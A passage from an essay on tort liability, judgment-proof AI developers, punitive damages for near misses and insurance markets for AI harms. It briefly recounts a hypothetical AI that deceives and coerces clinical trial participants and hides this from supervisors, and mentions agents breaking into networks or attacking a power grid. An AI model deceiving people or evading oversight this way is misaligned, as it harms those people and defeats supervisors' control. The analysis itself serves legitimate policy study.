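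For a developer with $600 million, negligence halves the number of accidents compared with strict liability but leaves victims as a group slightly worse off. Under strict liability, 2 percent of deployments lead to accidents and victims recover $600 million of their $1,000 million loss, so their expected uncompensated loss is $8 million per deployment. Under negligence, only 1 percent of deployments lead to accidents, but victims recover nothing from a careful developer, so their expected loss is $10 million.

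### How limited assets change activity

Limited assets also lead to too many deployments. A developer with $600 million in assets goes ahead with any deployment worth more than $22 million to it under strict liability, and any worth more than $18 million under negligence. The cost to society is $30 million with basic care and $28 million with full care.

A strictly liable developer with ample assets would drop the deployment worth $24 million, but a developer with only $600 million in assets launches it under either rule. Society loses $6 million under strict liability, because the developer takes only basic care, and $4 million under negligence. If the deployment is worth $20 million, the developer launches it only under negligence, and society loses $8 million. At this level of assets, strict liability still restrains activity somewhat better, but negligence leads to better care. A developer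 with $300 million behaves the same way under both rules. It takes no care, launches any deployment worth more than $15 million, and imposes a total cost of $50 million each time.

### What negligence's advantage depends on

These results assume that a careless developer always loses in court. Suppose claimants have only an even chance of proving that basic care was careless. For the developer with $600 million, basic care now costs $10 million plus $6 million in expected damages, which is less than the $18 million for full care. Full care would be cheaper only if the developer had more than $800 million, the same threshold as under strict liability.

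The causation rule can also raise the threshold for full care to $800 million, if courts reject claims over the half of basic-care accidents that full care would not have prevented. If proof is also uncertain, the threshold rises to $1,600 million, so even a developer that could pay for the whole harm would stop at basic care. Strict liability would lead that developer to take full care. Negligence also gives developers no incentive to take more care than courts require.

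Shavell's assumption about where the money for care comes from matters less here. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) shows that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if spending on precautions reduces what is left for victims. A developer that expects to lose everything in an accident then pays for precautions partly with money it would have lost anyway. But precautions in the example cost little compared with assets, so changing the assumption raises the thresholds only slightly, from $800 million to $802 million under strict liability and from $400 million to $410 million under negligence.

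A developer may also have losses beyond the damages a court awards, such as lost customers. The developer with $600 million takes full care even under strict liability if an accident would cost it more than $200 million in lost business. Managers may take care because they fear prison or don't want to hurt anyone. How they are paid matters too. Akey and Appel found that the pollution they studied rose mainly at companies whose executives' pay rewarded volatility in the share price.

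### Which developers are judgment-proof?

Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each make tens of billions of dollars in profit a year, so they could pay for a $1 billion accident with a few weeks' profit. For harms of that size, the judgment-proof problem arises only if a large corporate group can keep its assets out of claimants' reach, for example by having a thinly funded subsidiary run its most dangerous tests. A parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts.

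Standalone laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify, because much of their value comes from expected future profits. A laboratory with $20 billion in cash and a market value of $300 billion could pay a $50 billion judgment by selling new shares, if investors still wanted them. But if the accident convinced investors that the laboratory could not control its models, its value might drop to $30 billion before any court ruled, and victims would recover at most that much. The owners would already have lost $270 billion before paying anyone. The threat of such a loss gives them a strong reason to take care, even though little of the money reaches victims.

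That reason weakens when a laboratory is running out of money. If investors have already stopped funding it, its owners have little left to lose and may gamble on releasing a risky model quickly. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, adds that competition between laboratories also encourages risky releases, because spending money and computing power on safety can let a rival get ahead.

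The problem is clearest for small deployers. A startup with $2 million that runs the agent from the example faces expected damages of at most $100,000 even if it takes no care, so neither rule gives it much reason to spend $10 million on precautions. It can also be judgment-proof in the dosing case. Each injury costs only $50,000, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to thousands of people, and the startup would run out of money after 40 claims.

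Shavell suggests extending liability to companies that have assets and some control over the injurer. If the injurer is a small deployer, that company would often be the developer, which might then stop supplying small customers, as DuPont did with implant makers. Lawmakers could also require deployers to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can keep out some firms whose activity is worthwhile.

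Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Once a harm would take everything a developer has, a larger harm doesn't change the developer's choices. Suppose the accident in the example would cost $10,000 million. The extra layer of isolation costs $4 million and cuts the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, so it prevents $20 million of expected harm and is clearly worthwhile. A strictly liable developer with $1,500 million would skip it, because it would save the developer only $3 million in expected damages. Under negligence, if a court required the extra layer, any developer with at least $600 million would add it.

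So negligence becomes more useful as the harm grows, as long as courts know what precautions to require. But courts know least about precautions against disasters that have never happened. Even with the extra layer, each deployment in this example carries $80 million of expected harm. A developer that met the standard would ignore that harm when deciding whether to deploy.

Friedman proposes making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe when the one that caused it cannot pay in full, with riskier companies paying more. Suppose there are five equally risky developers with $600 million each, and one causes $1,000 million of harm. It pays $600 million, and the others pay $100 million each. Its own loss is still capped at $600 million, so under strict liability it still prefers basic care. But its competitors now have a reason to want full care, which would cut their combined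 expected payments from $8 million to $4 million. The developer's own costs would rise by only $2 million, so its competitors could pay it to take full care. They could also make full care a condition of sharing safety tools.

Five competitors may agree to such a deal, though they would need to be able to observe one another's precautions. The scheme would also only modestly increase the most that victims can recover, and a pandemic would still bankrupt every participant. Weil has made the same objection to sharing liability among a company, its programmers and the operator of a system, which he expects to raise the largest harm they could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

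### Evidence from oil wells and chemical plants

The best evidence that limited assets reduce care comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. Operators must plug their wells when production ends, whether or not they ran them carefully, so the obligation works much like strict liability. Small operators could often escape it by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or a similar guarantee. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of the guarantee depended on the operator's finances and safety record, so risky small firms had to adjust the most.

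Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the bond requirement. Each firm became subject to it at its first annual license renewal after March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 percent left the industry in the year the requirement took effect, compared with about 17 percent the year before. The exit rate of the largest fifth stayed at 7 percent. Output at the smaller firms fell by about 5 percent, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Many of these figures are in the paper's online appendix.

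Safety improved substantially. Firms leaving the industry had together been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month, which fell to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. The results for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for firms leaving the industry, because they rest mainly on comparing the years before and after the law, and other things may have changed over that time.

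The bonds had these effects even though many covered only a small part of the cost of plugging. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that operators who bond each well separately post $2 per foot of depth, while plugging costs about $16 per foot on average. The state still pays for many abandoned wells, and *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the current bill at $202 million.

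Akey and Appel studied the same problem inside corporate groups. Superfund liability is strict, but before 1998 federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected those tests and made parents liable as operators only if they had run the polluting plant themselves. The ruling gave parents more protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere.

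Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies and controlling for differences between parents and between chemicals. Where parents gained protection, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent over the next five years. Investment in cleaner production processes fell by 15 to 17 percent, and the changes were concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency. Output did not measurably increase. The protection seems to have reduced care without raising activity, perhaps because cleanup costs depend little on how much a plant produces.

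This is the closest evidence for what might happen if a large technology group moved dangerous work into a subsidiary. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* is also consistent with it, reporting that one more layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. But companies add layers for many reasons, so this correlation is much weaker evidence than a change in the law.

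A company can also hand dangerous work to a separate firm with few assets. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argue that American companies did this with jobs that expose workers to slow-acting diseases. They linked the expansion of liability for such diseases between 1967 and 1980 to substantial entry of small corporations into risky sectors of the US economy. This evidence is indirect, because the entry of small firms does not show that other companies handed work to them. The strategy works best when victims fall ill decades later, after the small firm has closed, whereas a break-in by an AI agent is usually discovered much sooner. Oil wells are another long-term hazard. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms, and that wells are less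 likely to be plugged after a transfer.

Together, these studies are strong evidence that companies take less care when they can leave others to pay for the harm. None of them compares strict liability with negligence, so Shavell's claim that negligence better preserves the incentive to take care when assets are limited still rests on theory.

### Punitive damages for near misses

If courts cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, they might collect them earlier, after accidents that could easily have been much worse. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes doing this through punitive damages. When an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, and that harm reveals a risk of a larger harm that nobody could pay for or insure, the court would add the expected cost of the larger harm to the award.

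Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that cannot find enough volunteers for a clinical trial it is running. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

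Not every injury says equally much about the larger risk. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* owed to a particular claimant:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's ordinary damages, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm that can be paid for, so *C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub> is the claimant's share of that total. *E*<sub>P</sub> is the elasticity of catastrophic risk with respect to the claimant's expected harm. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

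Suppose a model causes $5 million of dosing injuries, which are unrelated to any catastrophic risk and so have an elasticity of 0, and $5 million of break-ins, which have an elasticity of 1. The average elasticity is 0.5. If *N* is $50 million, a company that lost $1 million in a break-in would receive $50 million × 0.1 × 2, or $10 million, where 0.1 is its share of the total harm and 2 is its elasticity divided by the average. An injured patient would receive no punitive damages, which is sensible because checking doses against a drug database does nothing to stop an agent from attacking a power grid.

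In principle, such damages can correct the incentives of a judgment-proof developer. For example, the agent of the strictly liable developer with $600 million might also cause small break-ins that cost $5 million each, after 20 percent of deployments with basic care and 10 percent with full care. With ordinary damages alone, the developer's total cost is $23 million with basic care and $24.5 million with full care, so it chooses basic care. The large accident would leave $400 million unpaid, which is $8 million of expected harm per deployment with basic care. To collect that amount through the small break-ins, a court would add $40 million to each award. The developer's total cost would then be $31 million with basic care and $28.5 million with full care, the same as society's, so it would choose full care.

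The $40 million figure is adjusted for the fact that most deployments cause no small break-in. Weil does not make this adjustment in his clinical trial example. An award of $2 billion makes the developer face the whole $2 billion risk only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. If the smaller harm had a 10 percent chance of happening, the award would have to be $20 billion, which might also be more than the developer could pay.

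*N* is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests asking evaluators, for particular routes to catastrophe, how likely the model is to be capable of each one and how likely it would be to take it if it could. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being able to disable a power grid and a 1 percent chance of doing so if able, and the damage would be $100 billion, that route adds $100 million to the estimate. The sum of the known routes is a minimum. The estimate should reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it deployed the model.

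Experts' estimates of the risk would differ by large factors, and a jury would have to choose between them. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to the expected award. But errors would not cancel out for a developer with limited assets, because it would pay awards that are too low in full, while bankruptcy would shield it from part of any award that is far too high. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula in which damages grow with the number of warning signs present from a list. That would be more predictable, but Weil objects that it is arbitrary and only loosely tracks the risk.

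### Legal limits and hidden warnings

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless, or that was careful but strictly liable, would not owe them. Weil thinks state courts could drop this requirement, and legislatures certainly could. Some developers might meet the requirement anyway. For example, a jury could find that OpenAI was reckless to resume its cyber tests on 7 July despite the earlier warnings.

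The constitutional limits are a bigger obstacle, because no ordinary statute can remove them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will seldom be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. At nine to one, the participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion risk. Courts have some precedent for counting harm that did not happen. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the larger loss would have fallen on the company awarded the damages. A risk to millions of strangers is harder to count, because the Court ruled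 in 2007 that punitive damages may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit.

The proposal matters most when a small accident reveals a very large risk, and the ratio limit also restricts it most in those cases. Suppose Hugging Face proved $2 million in cleanup costs and the court valued the catastrophic risk from OpenAI's tests at $100 million. A nine-to-one limit would cap punitive damages at $18 million.

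Large awards for small accidents also give developers a reason to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Suppose the developer with $600 million can buy a filter for $3 million that cuts small break-ins from 20 percent of deployments to 2 percent but does nothing about the large accident. If each small break-in still brings $40 million in punitive damages, basic care with the filter costs the developer $25.9 million, less than the $28.5 million for full care. Society's cost rises to $33.1 million, and fewer small accidents occur to warn of the large risk.

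A court that applied the formula correctly would raise the award. Because small break-ins would be ten times rarer, the court would have to award $400 million in punitive damages for each one, which would make full care cheaper for the developer again. But that award is 80 times the ordinary damages, far above the usual constitutional limit. If the filter worked even better and only one deployment in a thousand caused a small break-in, taking all of the developer's $600 million would add only $0.6 million to its expected costs. No award could then stop the filter from saving the developer money.

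Weil concedes that developers might prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warning shots while doing little about the catastrophic risk. Weil therefore wants courts to give heavy weight to the elasticity, meaning how much preventing a given kind of accident also reduces the catastrophic risk. Punitive damages would then fall mainly on accidents whose cheapest remedy also makes a catastrophe less likely, and developers would gain less from a filter that stops only the smaller accidents. But courts can award these damages only after such an accident happens, and Weil accepts that the proposal would deter little if developers expected few of them.

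## Insurance: what it fixes and whether it can be bought

Punitive damages for near misses come too late if the first accident is the catastrophe. Insurance avoids that problem because the developer pays the premium before anything goes wrong. A liability insurer agrees to pay the damages a court awards against its policyholder, up to a limit, and charges according to what it expects to pay. If the law made a developer insure against the whole harm its agent could cause, victims could collect from the insurer even if the developer was nearly broke. Whether the developer would also take more care depends on how much of its behavior the insurer can observe.

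### Premiums and care

This table uses the earlier example of an agent that could cause $1,000 million of harm. It shows what a strictly liable developer would pay, in millions of dollars, if it had to insure the full harm and the premium equaled the insurer's expected claims.

| Care level | Cost of care | Premium if the insurer observes care | Developer's total | Premium if it cannot | Developer's total |
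|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Basic | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Full | 18 | 10 | 28 | 50 | 68 |

If the insurer can observe care, the developer's total cost equals society's, so it takes full care and pays $28 million. Its assets no longer affect the choice. A developer with $300 million in assets, which took no care when uninsured, now takes full care and drops the deployment worth only $24 million.

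Shavell's 2005 article on compulsory insurance compares it with a rule that companies must hold minimum assets. If only companies with at least $1 billion in assets could deploy agents, a developer with $600 million would have to give up a deployment worth $40 million, and society would lose a net gain of $12 million. With compulsory insurance, that developer pays its $28 million premium and goes ahead.

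If the insurer cannot observe care, it has to charge every developer the same. Precautions then save the developer nothing, so it takes none, and an insurer that understands this charges $50 million. This makes the strictly liable developer with $600 million less careful, since without insurance it would at least have taken basic care. Insurance still improves the activity level, because a developer with $300 million now launches only deployments worth more than $50 million, whereas before it launched any worth more than $15 million.

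Insurers usually deal with this problem by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. Suppose the developer with $600 million pays the first $600 million of any claim and insures only the remaining $400 million. With basic care, it spends $10 million on precautions, expects to pay $12 million toward claims and pays a premium of $8 million. It still prefers basic care, but it now bears the full $30 million that each deployment costs society. To prefer full care, it would have to bear at least $800 million of a claim itself, which is more than it has.

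An AI insurer could check whether a developer isolates its tests and keeps logs of what its agents do, but it would struggle to tell how seriously the staff take a strange result. It would have some advantages over a court because it could inspect the developer before an accident, require access to test results in the contract, and change the premium every year.

### Do insurers reduce risk?

The best evidence that insurers can reduce harm by pricing risk comes from leaking fuel tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied Michigan after it stopped using a public fund to pay for cleaning up leaks and left owners of underground tanks to buy private insurance. The fund had charged owners without regard to risk, while private insurers charged more for old and leak-prone tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent, mainly because owners closed or replaced bad tanks before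 they failed. Fuel tanks are the favorable case in Shavell's model because an insurer can easily find out how old a tank is.

Car insurance has been closer to the unfavorable case. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory, and found that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths. Insurers at the time knew drivers' ages and records but not how they drove day to day.

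Insurance for company directors may be the closest comparison for a frontier developer, because in both cases the risk depends on decisions by senior management. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that market for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered or improve how they were run.

Legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue (2012) argue that insurers often regulate safety better than governments do. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) reply that insurers often have little reason to regulate safety. If an insurer pays to find out which precautions work, its competitors may copy the results. It can also usually protect itself more cheaply by raising premiums or narrowing coverage.

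### The market in 2025 and 2026

Most businesses have been getting narrower cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers had asked for them, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents.

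*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three forms of exclusion. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a company's general liability policy if the harm arises out of generative AI. Another removes only the coverage for personal and advertising injury. The third removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from separate policies for products and completed work.

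Under the broadest form, a pharmacy chain's general liability insurer would owe nothing if the chain's chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose. The form would change less in the break-in case, because standard general liability policies already exclude electronic data from "property damage". A company whose agent damages someone else's systems has to rely on technology or cyber insurance.

It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusions. In July an insurance lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were filing with state regulators to use them, but a Verisk executive who had helped write them did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Rosanes (2026) reported that they were on thousands of policies by September, in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. In November, Lucas (2026) reported that AI exclusions were also spreading through professional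 liability policies, in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

Some insurers want to go further. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's version would bar claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has a commercial interest, since brokers earn money by placing cover, but his concern is reasonable because businesses now use AI in so much of their work that almost any claim might involve it.

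Most policies still do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) notes in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this omission could lead to disputes over claims. The law firm Fenwick compares this to the early years of cyber risk. Insurers first covered hacking by accident under old policies, then excluded it, and later sold separate cyber insurance.

Separate AI insurance already exists on a small scale. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Two newer firms, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offer policies with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also publishes a safety standard for AI agents and has companies audited against it, to try to make care observable. Limits of this size would cover a few hundred dosing injuries at $50,000 each, but only a few percent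 of the $1 billion accident.

The leading laboratories have found it hard to buy more insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though some of the newspaper's sources put the figure lower. OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims.

### What Anthropic told investors

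A company must disclose its risks before selling shares to the American public, and Anthropic was unusually frank about liability in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October. Anthropic warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", the Associated Press reported (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026).

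Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports Anthropic's disclosure that agents may work inside customers' systems for days at a time and could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's contracts cap what customers can claim, but the company told investors that these caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an agent causes the harm. It also said the law has not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. A contract with a customer does not limit what a third party can claim.

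Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It believes the harm from a severe incident could be too large or too unfamiliar for all insurers combined to cover (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Its insurance has already failed to pay the full cost of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and it has promised some customers indemnities with no upper limit (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

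Companies have reason to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, because shareholders can sue over risks it left out. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of how likely a severe incident is. The statement about insurers' capacity is more informative, since Anthropic has presumably tried to buy the cover.

Anthropic hardly needs insurance for ordinary accidents. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand, enough to pay for the accident in the example more than a hundred times over. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so much of that money may be gone by the time a court awards damages. Small deployers, by contrast, need insurance even for moderate harms and are the customers most exposed to the new exclusions.

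### Why insurers hesitate

Insurers set prices mainly from past claims. They have decades of data on house fires and car crashes but almost none on AI agents that break into computers. Even a few years of AI claims might be a poor guide. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect harm from models that are not good enough at their tasks to become rarer as the technology improves. Harm from capable models that pursue goals in conflict with their users' may become more frequent and severe, in which case past claims would understate future losses.

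Uncertainty also makes competition risky for insurers. Suppose five of them estimate the expected harm of the same deployment at $4 million, $7 million, $10 million, $13 million and $16 million, and the true figure is $10 million. The insurer with the lowest estimate wins the customer and loses money on average. Insurers know this, so each adds a margin for possible error or declines to quote.

A more basic difficulty is that many companies build on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 100 pharmacy chains, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the chains' errors are unrelated, the chance of more than five claims in a year is less than one in a thousand, so a reserve of $50 million is nearly always enough. If all 100 use the same model and a single fault would hit them all at once, the insurer still expects to pay $10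 million a year, but it needs a reserve of $1 billion. If investors want an extra 10 percent a year for putting their money at risk, the reserve costs $5 million a year in the first case and $100 million in the second, so each chain's premium rises from about $150,000 to $1.1 million for the same expected loss.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon made the same distinction to the Financial Times in 2025. He said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. Insurers spread such risks through reinsurance (insurance for insurers), but that doesn't help much if reinsurers everywhere are exposed to the same model.

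Exclusions are partly a response to this problem. Joe Lam, the Verisk executive, told Jergler that without exclusions underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". Other underwriters may prefer to cover AI for an additional premium, because a policy that excludes it is becoming less useful to a business.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and manufacturers did not want to supply reactors if one accident could ruin them. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since extended several times, most recently to the end of 2065.

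In the first layer, the operator of a large reactor must carry as much private insurance as insurers will sell, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. The second layer is an industry pool. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion.

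That sum is also the cap on liability for a single accident. If the damage is greater, Congress has promised to consider how to compensate the remaining victims, but it has not committed to any payment. The government used to cover the first $500 million above the private insurance, until the industry pool replaced that coverage under a 1975 amendment.

The act concentrates, or "channels", the cost on the operator. Victims can still sue a company that supplied a faulty valve, but the operator's cover pays the damages, whoever is liable. Channeling saves scarce insurance, because otherwise the operator, the reactor's manufacturer and every supplier would each need a policy against the same accident, and insurers would have to hold reserves for every policy.

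The act also imposes strict liability, but only for an accident that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Defendants must then waive several defenses, including that they took reasonable care, that the victim was careless, and that the claim came too late under state law. The NRC has never declared one, and it decided that even the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify. Insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after that accident, and gave money to evacuated families within days. About 2,000 people who said the radiation had made them ill lost in court because they could not prove it.

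### Safety and subsidy

The pool gives each owner a financial stake in how its competitors run their plants. Within months of Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect and grade every American plant. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with much of the later improvement in safety. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, considers the grades when setting premiums.

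It is hard to say how much of this the Price-Anderson Act caused. The pool existed for several years before the accident, and the industry created nothing like the institute in that time. In 1979 the industry mostly feared that one more meltdown would turn the public and the NRC against every nuclear operator. The NRC tightened its rules at the same time.

The pool does little to punish carelessness, because the owner of the reactor that fails pays the same $166 million as the owner of a well-run one. Nuclear operators still have a strong reason to be careful, since a meltdown destroys a plant worth billions of dollars. An AI developer lacks that reason, because after an agent breaks into someone's network, the model still works and the developer can keep selling it.

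Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure the harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) valued the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of the reactor's electricity. The estimates differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about accidents that have hardly ever happened. Anyone pricing a cap for AI would have the same problem, with even less data.

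Kierans and colleagues also point out that capping liability does not limit the harm. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima disaster at 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, or more than four times the American limit. Japan had no cap, but the operator carried only 120 billion yen of insurance, so the state had to keep the company in business to pay the victims. A cap reduces what victims receive only if the defendant could have paid more without it. Few American utilities could find $16 billion on their own, so the pool probably leaves victims better off than unlimited liability for a single company would.

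### Proposals for AI

Weil would require developers to carry insurance, with more cover required as a model's capabilities become more dangerous. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarizes the plan, which also includes strict liability and punitive damages for harms too large to insure. A model that can break into corporate networks would need far more cover than one that can only draft letters. A developer that could not find affordable cover could not release its model.

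That veto is attractive if insurers refuse because the model is dangerous, but less so if they refuse because they lack data or capital. An agent deployment worth $40 million that costs society $28 million should go ahead, but compulsory insurance would stop it if nobody sold the cover. Scaling the cover to capability would also give developers a reason not to look hard for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would raise the premium. Tests for those capabilities would therefore have to be compulsory too, and somebody other than the developer would have to run them.

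Weil and colleagues, some of whom work for a Japanese insurer, suggest a more selective version. They recommend strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and premiums that depend on safety standards and certification. They also expect insurers to cover liability for near misses. American insurers, however, are moving to narrow coverage. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes a new ISO form, intended for use from January 2026, that excludes all punitive damages. If developers cannot insure those awards, plaintiffs again cannot collect more in punitive damages than the developer has.

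Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) borrows more directly from the nuclear industry. It proposes that frontier developers alone should be liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused a catastrophe. Liability would be strict but capped, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to respond as they did in nuclear power, by modeling how accidents could happen, inspecting developers and lobbying for stricter regulation. Making the developer alone liable would save insurance capacity, as it does for reactors. But reactor operators control their plants, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model often has little control over what a careless deployer does with it.

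A companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort for losses too large for private insurers to pay. Developers would have to pay the state a fee based on the risk they create. For example, if a developer's models carried a one in 10,000 chance per year of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $100 million a year, and halving the risk would save the developer $50 million. The state would not need to hold $1 trillion, because much of the scheme's purpose is to make developers pay for risk while they can still reduce it. Trout would spend the fees on safety research.

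The fee would depend on surveys of experts, some of whom would work for the developers. To discourage lying, Trout would also ask each expert to predict the others' answers, and would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This may encourage honesty, but it won't produce an accurate estimate if nobody knows the risk. If honest experts' estimates range from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the right fee could be anything from $10 million to $1 billion. Still, any fee in that range would improve the incentives of a developer that now pays nothing for this risk, provided the fee fell when the developer became safer.

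*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) raises a political objection to this kind of public backing. Private insurers can handle harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses, such as those from a chatbot's false answers. Larger risks may need the state as a reinsurer, but Tran asks why taxpayers should underwrite private technology that does not clearly serve the public the way vaccines do. Trout's fee partly answers this objection, because a developer that pays the full price of its risk gets no subsidy. But the industry might lobby for a low fee, and nobody could prove it was too low until after a catastrophe.

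### Which rule is easier to insure?

Negligence liability is cheaper to insure, because a careful developer should seldom have to pay damages. In the example, a strictly liable developer that takes full care pays $10 million to insure each deployment. Under negligence, the premium would have to cover only legal costs and the risk that a court wrongly finds the developer careless. If courts made that mistake after one accident in five, expected claims would be $2 million per deployment.

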